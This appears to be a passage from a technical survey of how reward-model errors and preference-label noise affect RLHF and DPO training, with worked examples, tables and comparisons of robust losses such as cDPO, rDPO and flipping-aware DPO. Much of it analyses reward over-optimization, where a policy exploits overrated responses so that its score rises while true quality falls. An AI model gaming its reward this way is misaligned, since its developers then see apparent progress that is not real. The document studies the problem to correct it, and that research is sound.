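The true reward often improves before it declines. Suppose that ten of the 99 correctly scored responses are good, with a true reward and a score of 1. The average true reward rises from 0.09 under the reference policy to 0.16 at $\beta = 1$, as the good responses become more common. It then falls to 0.09 at $\beta = 0.5$ and to −0.67 at $\beta = 0.25$, where the policy mostly produces the single overrated response. The average score rises throughout, from 0.12 to 1.80, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

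Having people judge a policy's outputs throughout training is too expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a large "gold" reward model instead. Researchers train a smaller reward model to imitate the gold model, then train the policy on the smaller model's scores (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They can then plot the gold score as a substitute for the true reward. Much of the later evidence uses this method, so its "true" rewards are also the outputs of a reward model.

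Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tested how wrong labels affect PPO. They trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on labels without added noise and another after randomly reversing 30% of the labels. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, supplied the gold scores.

The gold score improved throughout training with the clean reward model but declined in the later stages with the noisy one. The policy also moved further from the reference policy with the noisy model. The policy trained with the clean model had a win rate of 74.3%, against 48.7% for the policy trained with the noisy model. GPT-4 judges a policy's answers against reference answers from the dataset in the paper's evaluations.

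Random label flips alone would not obviously cause a late decline. With unlimited data, reversing 30% of labels narrows the gaps between scores, but the better response remains the more likely winner of every pair. Even a pair on which judges never disagreed would have a gap of only $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Narrower gaps should keep the policy closer to the reference, yet Zhang and colleagues observed the opposite. The reward model probably learned some of the individual wrong labels, which gave it large errors on particular kinds of response. Any rescaling of the scores during PPO would also undo the narrowing and enlarge the errors.

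In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues ranked the pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, by a reward model's loss on each pair during training. They then trained new reward models on different halves of the data and used each to train a policy with PPO. On helpfulness prompts, the policy from the lowest-loss half won 40.7% of its comparisons and lost 21.6%. The policy from the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%, and the policy from the highest-loss half won 20.3% and lost 30.0%. On harmlessness prompts, the policy from the lowest-loss half won 64.3% of its comparisons, and the policy from the full dataset won 40.3%.

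Dropping half the labels therefore improved the policy, even though the dropped half must have included difficult pairs with correct labels as well as mistakes. The paper's own method trains two reward models together, each on the low-loss pairs selected by the other. With 40% of labels reversed, it averaged 68.2% accuracy across the test sets, compared with 62.8% for ordinary training.

### Reweighting old comparisons as the policy changes

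Over-optimization can happen even if every label is correct, because the policy's responses become less like those in the reward model's training data. Ackermann and colleagues point out that if the reward model is misspecified, the best fit to the old responses is generally not the best fit to the new ones, so more comparisons from the old policy would not remove the difference.

A two-dimensional problem illustrates how reward errors affect a policy during training. The policy chooses a point on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface over that plane, and the reward model is a neural network with four hidden units. The network ranks points near the starting policy well, but its accuracy drops as the policy moves away, and the true reward rises at first and then falls.

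Collecting new comparisons would help but costs money. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. For a current policy $\pi_t$ and a starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the weight of a pair is

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

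If the current policy gives the preferred response three times as often as before and the rejected response half as often, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. This importance weighting makes the weighted loss on old pairs equal, on average, to the unweighted loss on pairs from the current policy. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so the researchers retrain it after every 100,000 training samples. They also move the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy, because the new reward model should be accurate there.

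They tested the method on summarizing forum posts and on short chatbot conversations, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the gold standard. The table shows each policy's win rate against the datasets' reference responses.

| Task and policy | Before preference training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | With correction, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
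| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The corrected version beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all six cases, with larger gains on summaries than on chat. The first row averages three runs, and the other rows come from one run each. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

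It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Large weights make training unstable, so in the language-model experiments Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. A weight of 1.5 becomes 1.0004, and even a weight of one million becomes 1.014. The retrained reward model therefore had almost the same training data as the original.

An ablation, which tested parts of the method separately, also suggests that most of the gain comes from moving the reference point. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the reference point without retraining the reward model raised that to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. This further gain of one to four points is close to the variation between runs, which was about three points for the same model in the main experiment. Weakening the KL penalty alone also improved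 PPO, but less than the full method did.

Reweighting also leaves the labels as they are, so the retrained reward model would still learn any bias in them.

### Collecting new feedback during training

New comparisons from the current policy can correct errors that old data cannot. In the example with 100 responses, two random draws from the reference policy include the overrated response and an ordinary one only 2.0% of the time. Training at $\beta = 0.5$ makes the policy produce the overrated response more often, which raises this share to 45.8%. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model would prefer the ordinary response in 73% of these pairs, so new comparisons would soon provide strong evidence that the reward model scores the other response too highly.

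Kang proves that the total expected regret of greedy online learning stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds it runs. Regret here is the true reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward model ranks first. In each round, the current policy writes a set of responses, a judge picks the best, and the learner refits the reward model to all the choices so far and computes the next policy from it. The method is greedy because it always uses its current best estimate and never deliberately explores uncertain responses. Earlier bounds were for the regret of the whole randomized policy and allowed it to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

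The proof depends on the fact that a fitted reward function either picks the best response for practically every prompt or loses at least some minimum amount on average. Any function that loses this much fits the judges' choices measurably worse than the true reward function does. The chance that such a function still fits best therefore shrinks exponentially as choices accumulate, so the expected losses add up to a finite total.

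These steps require four assumptions:

- The class of reward functions that the learner considers contains the true one, so the reward model is not misspecified.
- That class is compact, which keeps the rewards bounded and lets a finite set of functions approximate the whole class.
- Under every function in the class, the best response to each prompt leads the others by at least a fixed margin.
- The learner finds the function with the lowest loss exactly.

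The first assumption excludes most of the systematic errors that cause over-optimization. Judges must also choose according to the multinomial logit model, which allows them to be inconsistent but not to share a bias. The guarantee also covers only the top-ranked response. If three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and the reward model scores them 2, 1.9 and 0, the regret is zero. But with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy gives the second response 44% of the time, compared with 24% under the true rewards.

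A fixed limit can also be enormous. The proof allows for training to make an informative response up to $e^{2B/\beta}$ times rarer, where $B$ is the largest reward. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 500 million. For pairs, the limit grows with the fourth power of this factor, which would permit more than $10^{34}$ rounds of mistakes.

Kang's simulation went much better than that, with average regret over 50 runs falling almost to zero before round 100. It used six possible responses, a reward function with 25 parameters, and $\beta$ between 0.33 and 1. Kang had searched for a problem in which the best response always led by at least 0.2, and the paper acknowledges that the optimizer and the fitted class did not fully meet the theorem's conditions. The results support collecting fresh feedback but offer little reassurance about a reward model that stays fixed while the policy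 trains.

### Accurate scores can still teach slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor source of reward. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to reward variance, the variance of the scores across the current policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

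Reward variance matters because policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample responses and make those with above-average scores more likely. If a policy usually gives one of three responses and their scores are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, each score is so close to the average that the policy hardly changes. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 would rank the responses in the same order but with 10,000 times the variance.

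Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. A 10,000-fold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum about 22 times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the surrogate. Razin and colleagues also construct extreme cases in which training with a perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long, while training with one that orders almost every pair wrongly is fast because it scores one good response far above the rest.

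To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on several reward functions and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixes of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback data. For a sixth, they compressed the true reward so that it kept responses in the correct order but separated them poorly. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them. The table shows three of the five trained models, the compressed reward and the true reward.

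| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Model trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

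Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first two or so passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. On UltraFeedback, the increase in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate reward designed to produce slow improvement. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

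High variance in reward scores makes training raise those scores faster, whether or not they are accurate. Random errors also increase the variance but add no information about quality. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in surrogate reward, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. Razin and colleagues also found that with longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer training lasts.

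### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Once training reaches the optimum of the regularized objective, no reward error can help, because the loss $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is never negative. But training usually stops earlier, when an error can still speed up or slow down progress. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by this effect.

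Their analysis follows the policy's probabilities through training. It covers a single prompt, with no KL penalty and with exact gradients instead of samples. In the simplest case each response has its own adjustable number $h(y)$, and its probability is proportional to $\exp(h(y))$. During training this number changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}h(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - V\big),$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average score. A response gains when it scores above average, but the gain is also proportional to how often the policy already gives that response. A common, fairly good response can therefore grow faster than a rare, excellent one.

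The rewards in a simulation by Shang and colleagues illustrate the effect: 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all the others. Suppose the policy starts by giving the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 10%. The average reward is −0.80, so $h$ grows at a rate of 0.018 for the best response and 0.16 for the mediocre one. If the mediocre response reaches 50% while the best is still at 1%, the rates are 0.011 and 0.44. The best response now becomes rarer, because $h$ grows much faster for the mediocre one and probabilities must sum to one. By the time the mediocre response reaches 99.9% and the best falls to 0.01%, the rates are 0.0016 for the mediocre response and 0.00002 for the best, and training has almost stopped.

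Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1. At the start, $h$ grows at 0.020 for the best response and falls at 0.002 for the mediocre one, so the policy moves straight towards the best response. In the simulation, the policy avoided the mediocre response when the scores were wrong. With correct scores it stalled there, and the stall was longer when the best response was rarer at the start.

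Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the policy initially gives the best response with probability $p$, it takes time at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ to escape from the mediocre one. With the beneficial error, it approaches the best reward in time at most proportional to $1/p$. Ignoring constants, these bounds are fairly close, with a ratio of about 3 when $p$ is one in a million, but the difference between them grows as $p$ shrinks.

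The same reasoning applies to other errors, with the results below.

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A poor response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy learns the poor response |
| A poor response scores above the initial average but below the best one, and starts out more common than the best | Harmful: training can stall on the poor response |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the initial average | Benign, unless the response is the best one |
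| A very rare response gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre response scores low, and starts out more common than the best | Beneficial: training avoids stalling on it |

The harm in the second row could not be predicted from the final ranking of the responses. The reward model still ranks the best response first, but the policy spends a long time on a poor response before reaching the best one.

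The theorem behind the entry for rare responses covers only a limited training time, and the longer that time is, the rarer the responses must be. It is therefore consistent with the example in which one overrated response out of 100 reached 96.8%, since that figure is for the end of training. With rewards between −1 and 1, features of length one and an error of 2, the theorem guarantees that the error changes the policy by at most 5 percentage points up to time 1 if the affected responses start with a combined probability below about 2 in a million. For time 2, the limit is about 1 in 10 billion. Errors on rare responses are therefore benign in short training runs but may become harmful in longer ones.

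In a language model, training on one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Shang and colleagues show that this affects whether learning a mediocre response keeps the policy from learning the best one. If the model's internal features for the two responses point in similar directions, the policy can still move from the mediocre response to the best one. If they point in opposing directions, it may never reach the best one. Giving a mediocre answer a low score is therefore most useful when learning that answer would keep the policy from the right one, and least useful when the answer is an early version of the right one.

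Shang and colleagues tested this on the practical question of whether to give credit for partly correct answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two extra instructions, such as beginning with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the answer followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward allowed it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both rewards generally worked.

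The result has exceptions. In some cases with very unequal instructions, the model quickly learned both with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. An all-or-nothing reward also provides no signal when a group of samples contains no fully correct answer. If the policy follows both instructions in 1% of its answers, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. The classification also doesn't yet explain most differences between reward models, because the evaluation metrics that Shang and colleagues built on it still only weakly predict how well a trained policy performs.

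## What do wrong labels do to training on pairs?

When a label is wrong, DPO raises the probability of the worse response and lowers that of the better one. If errors are equally common on every pair and affect fewer than half the labels, the correct labels outweigh them. The policy then still tends to learn the right order, but with smaller gaps between the scores. If errors are concentrated on certain kinds of pairs, the policy can learn the wrong order on those pairs, and more data with the same errors will not fix it.

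### The weight of a wrong label

Let $m = g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)$ be the margin, the implicit score of the response labelled as better minus that of the other response. The DPO gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The label determines the direction of the update, and the margin $m$ determines its weight, $\sigma(-m)$. At the start of training, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the policy later scores the better response two points higher. A correctly labeled pair then has a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.119, while a wrongly labeled pair has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.881. If one in ten of these pairs is labeled wrongly, the wrong labels account for 45% of the total weight.

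Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *ROPO* that wrong labels make DPO's weighting risky. DPO gives a pair a large weight when the policy disagrees with the label. This helps if the label is right, but DPO gives the same weight if the label is wrong.

### A constant flip rate

Suppose judges prefer the first of two responses with probability $p$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels then flip. By the formula given earlier, the label favors the first response with probability $\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$. If $m$ is now the first response's score minus the second's, the average DPO loss is $-\tilde p\log\sigma(m) - (1-\tilde p)\log\sigma(-m)$. Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - \tilde p$, so the loss is lowest at $m = \log\big(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)\big)$. With a true preference of 0.9 and 20% flips, $\tilde p$ is 0.74, so the fitted gap shrinks from $\log(0.9/0.1)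 = 2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$.

The order survives because

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big),$$

which has the same sign as $p - \tfrac12$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Liang and colleagues prove an equivalent formula. The table gives the fitted gap for three true preferences.

| True preference | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
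| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Wide gaps shrink the most, because no fitted gap can exceed $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, which is 1.39 when the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is 20%. But even a small gap can change the policy a lot. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1.05 multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing the better response rather than the worse one by about 35,000.

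Wrong labels also make the gaps inconsistent when pairs share responses. For example, if three responses have true rewards spaced 2.20 points apart and 20% of labels are flipped, the best gap is 1.05 for each neighbouring pair and 1.34 for the outer pair. But two gaps of 1.05 would put the outer responses 2.09 apart. Training DPO on all three pairs gives a compromise of about 0.82 between neighbours, which keeps the responses in the right order.

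These figures assume many labels for each kind of pair. Most datasets have one label per pair, and a large policy can memorize it, because the loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows. Liang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained Llama-2-7B to summarize forum posts. With the original labels, a second pass through the data raised DPO's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. With 20% of labels flipped, the win rate fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three.

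### When flips depend on the pair

If the flip rate varies between kinds of pairs, the formula applies to each kind separately. The order reverses for any kind with a flip rate above one half, even if the average over the dataset is much lower.

The length-biased reward model described earlier mislabels 35% of pairs overall, but 69% of those in which the better answer is shorter. On these pairs the fitted gap is $\log(0.31/0.69) = -0.80$, so DPO learns to prefer the worse answer. If every pair had the same 35% chance of being mislabeled, DPO would still learn to prefer the better answer in each.

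### How accuracy falls as noise rises

Im and Li prove a guarantee for training that stops early, as fine-tuning usually does, instead of running until the loss reaches its minimum. It covers DPO and two related losses, and it makes three main assumptions:

- The model's final-layer embeddings of the prompts lie on a sphere, clustered around two directions. Prompts in one cluster have one correct answer, and prompts in the other have the opposite answer.
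- Each label flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$.
- Training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

Early updates depend on the average embedding of each cluster, weighted by its labels. Random flips shrink this signal by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ without changing its direction on average, so the question is whether the signal still stands out from sampling error. The theorem states that for $N$ training pairs and flip rates up to

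$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

the share of new pairs that the policy orders wrongly is, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions, $\gamma$ measures how tightly the clusters concentrate, and $c$ is a constant. The angle between the clusters must also be large enough. With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is about $10^{-15}$ for $\gamma = 1$ but 0.47 for $\gamma = 1/8$, so the guarantee is very weak in the second case. The number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, apart from logarithmic terms, so training with 40% of labels flipped takes about nine times as many pairs as training with 20% flipped. As the flip rate nears 50%, the expected error rate rises roughly linearly towards one half.

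Im and Li found the same pattern in simulations and when they fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on statements about AI behaviour. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on statements about willingness to make acausal trades than on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. The two clusters' average embeddings were 18.3 apart in the first set and 5.1 apart in the second. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the clusters more widely in both sets and tolerated noise better. These tests measure whether the policy picks the right answer, which is simpler than writing a good one.

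Im and Li expect the guarantee to hold when flip rates vary between examples, with $\varepsilon$ replaced by the average rate. This seems justified only if the flips are unrelated to the embeddings. A length bias, for example, would both shrink the average embedding and shift it in a consistent direction.

Experiments on written responses had already found a similar curve. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summaries and dialogue, using an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model with 45% of the labels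 wrong, but not with 50%.

The 30-point drop occurred only at very high noise rates, but later papers, including those by Liang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, cite it as a general warning. When Liang and colleagues flipped 20% of labels in tests on two 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets, DPO's win rate fell by 1.5 to 14.4 points.

Gao and colleagues also found that random flips, inconsistent judgments and Gaussian score errors did similar harm at the same flip rate. This is surprising, since Gaussian errors mostly reverse pairs with close scores. One possible reason is that a narrow win adds as much to the win rate as a wide one. None of these three kinds of noise favours a particular type of response. Xu and colleagues instead flipped labels according to response length and other features. On the HH Golden dataset, flipping 10% of labels this way cut DPO's win rate from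 87.0% to 34.1%.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, strengthening regularization, either by raising $\beta$ or by randomly switching off more of the network during training, had little effect or made results worse. Dropping pairs with a small reward gap helped against Gaussian errors and inconsistent judgments, even when it removed over half the data. It did not help against random flips, which are as common on wide gaps as on narrow ones. The filter used the true reward to measure the gaps, so it probably worked better than one based on an ordinary reward model would.

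### Label smoothing

The simplest correction treats every label as probably right. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO, mixes the loss on the given label with the loss on its reverse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label}) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{flipped label}).$$

Reversing a label adds the margin $m$ to the DPO loss, so giving the reversed label weight $\varepsilon$ and the original label weight $1-\varepsilon$ produces the loss $\mathcal{L}(\text{label}) + \varepsilon m$. The extra term penalizes large margins. For a single label, the loss is lowest at $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$, which is a margin of 1.39 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, so the policy can no longer keep lowering the loss by widening the margin.

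Smoothing limits memorization but does not undo the shrinkage. If the true preference is 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, the labels show a preference of 0.74. Smoothing mixes in another 20% of reversed labels, which lowers the target to 0.644 and the fitted gap from 1.05 to 0.59.

### The unbiased loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove the shrinkage by subtracting the loss on the flipped label instead of adding it. To see where their formula comes from, look for weights $a$ and $b$ that make $a\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label}) + b\,\mathcal{L}(\text{flipped label})$ equal, on average, to the loss on the clean label. The given label is clean with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. The clean loss must therefore have a total weight of one and the reversed loss a total weight of zero:

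$$(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b = 1, \qquad \varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)b = 0.$$

Solving these equations gives the loss of robust DPO, or rDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{flipped label})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For example, a correct label with a margin of 1 has a DPO loss of 0.313. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the rDPO loss is −0.020 if the observed label is correct and 1.647 if it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, as intended.

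The price is more variance. A flip changes the rDPO loss by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times as much as it changes the DPO loss, so the variance from flips is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as large. This factor is 2.8 at 20% flips and 25 at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained policy's reward and the best achievable reward is of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

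where $d$ is the number of policy parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Matching the guarantee for clean labels therefore takes 2.8 or 25 times as much data. The proof covers policies whose log probabilities are linear in fixed features, and the reference policy's responses must cover those features well.

rDPO also assumes that the developer knows $\varepsilon$. If the developer uses $\varepsilon'$ instead, the target preference becomes $(\tilde p - \varepsilon')/(1-2\varepsilon')$. In the example with $\tilde p = 0.74$, the correct value of 0.2 recovers the true preference of 0.9, while a guess of 0.1 gives 0.8. A guess of 0.3 gives 1.1, which is not a valid probability, so the loss has no minimum and the margin grows without limit. Guessing too high can therefore do more damage than guessing too low.

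Labels alone are not enough to determine the right value of $\varepsilon$. A true preference of 0.9 with 20% of labels flipped gives the same expected label frequencies as a true preference of 0.74 with no flips. Chowdhury and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ by testing several values on held-out data, but if the held-out labels contain the same errors, a good fit to them does not prove that the policy is good.

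Chowdhury and colleagues set the share of flipped labels to 40% in a film-review test. Trained on these labels, rDPO reached an average true reward of 0.99, DPO 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99.

### A flip probability for each pair

Flipping-aware DPO, by Xu and colleagues, replaces the single flip rate with a probability $\varepsilon_{\tilde x}$ for each pair, estimated from features such as response length. If $p_\theta = \sigma(m)$ is the policy's predicted probability that the label is right before any flip, the loss is

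$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FA}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_{\tilde x})\,p_\theta + \varepsilon_{\tilde x}\,(1-p_\theta)\big].$$

The resulting gradient weight is DPO's weight multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_{\tilde x})\,p_\theta}{(1-2\varepsilon_{\tilde x})\,p_\theta + \varepsilon_{\tilde x}}.$$

At $\varepsilon_{\tilde x} = 0.5$ this factor is zero, so the pair has no influence. Above 0.5 the weight is negative, so training reverses the label. The table compares the weights of all four losses when the flip probability is 0.2.

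| Margin in favour of the label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |

cDPO and rDPO shift DPO's weights by a constant, so labels that the policy contradicts still get the largest updates. rDPO even increases the weight of wrong labels, and relies on a similar increase for the more numerous correct ones. Flipping-aware DPO nearly ignores a label that the policy strongly contradicts. ROPO, Liang and colleagues' method, also reduces these weights, then removes the pairs with the highest loss and adds newly generated ones.

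Xu and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the same optimal policy as clean labels if the estimated flip probabilities are correct. They also prove that these estimates converge if the policy's predicted preferences are correct. Neither result guarantees that training will get both the flip probabilities and the preferences right. They first train the model that estimates the flip probabilities, then alternate between updating it and updating the policy. On HH Golden with 20% flips, adding this first step raised accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6%.

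With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, flipping-aware DPO ordered 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO. The test suited the method because the flips came from a logistic model of response features, the same kind of model the method fits. A length bias would be harder to correct, because the features cannot represent directional errors. In the earlier example, the method would estimate a flip probability of about 35% for both kinds of pair, which is too low to reverse any labels.

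### How the corrections perform

Liang and colleagues compared the global corrections with their own method at several flip rates. The table shows win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against an older OpenAI model for UltraFeedback and against the dataset's preferred responses for summaries.

| Model and data | Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
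| | cDPO | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| | rDPO | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% |
| | ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | DPO | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |
| | cDPO | 52.2% | 47.4% | 43.0% |
| | rDPO | 54.8% | 49.0% | 46.0% |
| | ROPO | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

rDPO lost less than DPO as noise increased, but it started lower and was clearly better only on summaries. ROPO's lead on summaries was already 22 points without added flips, so much of it may come from the new training pairs. On UltraFeedback, its modified loss alone scored 86.3% at 40% flips, which suggests that reducing the weight of contradicted labels does help.

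More recent tests also show limits to global corrections. In *CompassDPO* (2026), cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline on safety data with up to 30% of labels flipped, but performance still fell noticeably. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) added no flips in their main comparison, and cDPO beat plain DPO in only 3 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Their method divides each pair's influence between the given label, its reverse and a tie, depending on the policy's margin. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

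Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a weight between zero and one. At one, the label is used as in ordinary DPO; at one half, it has no influence; and at zero, it is fully reversed. Most labels keep a weight of one, and only those that the policy clearly contradicts get a lower one. Luo and colleagues report that as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, the win rate did not fall and was higher than that of DPO on clean labels. Their consistency proof requires the first fit to point in the right direction, which a strong shared bias could prevent.

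Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels when each pair has only one label. If a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped and the true reward gap $g$ is known, the best possible test still misjudges whether the label was flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|g|})$, which is 27% at a gap of one point and 12% at two. Finding every flip in a large dataset of $n$ pairs requires gaps of about $\log n$, or 11 points for 60,000 pairs. Labels from several independent judges would make flips easier to detect.

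## Are rankings more sensitive to wrong labels than pairs?

A ranking is more likely than a pair to contain a mistake because more comparisons must be correct. But most wrong rankings only swap two neighbouring responses, so they still push the policy mostly in the right direction. Whether rankings are more sensitive therefore depends on the measure of sensitivity and the kind of errors the reward model makes.

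### How often a label contains a mistake

Take four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the reward model adds an independent Gaussian error to each score, so that the difference between any two scores has a standard deviation of 1. By the flip formula given earlier, the reward model reverses a pair 15.9% of the time at a gap of one point, 2.3% at two points and 0.13% at three. The four responses form three pairs with a gap of one, two with a gap of two and one with a gap of three, so the average flip rate is

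$$\frac{3(15.9\%) + 2(2.3\%) + 0.13\%}{6} = 8.7\%.$$

The reward model therefore orders 91% of pairs correctly.

The full ranking is correct only if A scores above B, B above C, and C above D. Each of these comparisons fails 15.9% of the time. In the worst case, no two fail together, and the ranking is correct 52.4% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, all three would succeed with probability 0.841³, or 59.5%. This is an upper limit, because an error that raises B's score makes B more likely to score above C but also more likely to score wrongly above A. All three comparisons are therefore less likely to succeed together than if they were independent. Numerical integration gives about 56%, so a reward model with 91% pair accuracy gets about 44% of these rankings wrong.

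The pair made of the highest- and lowest-scored responses is much safer. Its label is wrong only if the top scorer is truly worse than the bottom scorer. That can happen in three ways:

- D gets the highest score, so D has outscored A.
- A gets the lowest score, so again D has outscored A.
- C gets the highest score and B the lowest, so C has outscored A and D has outscored B.

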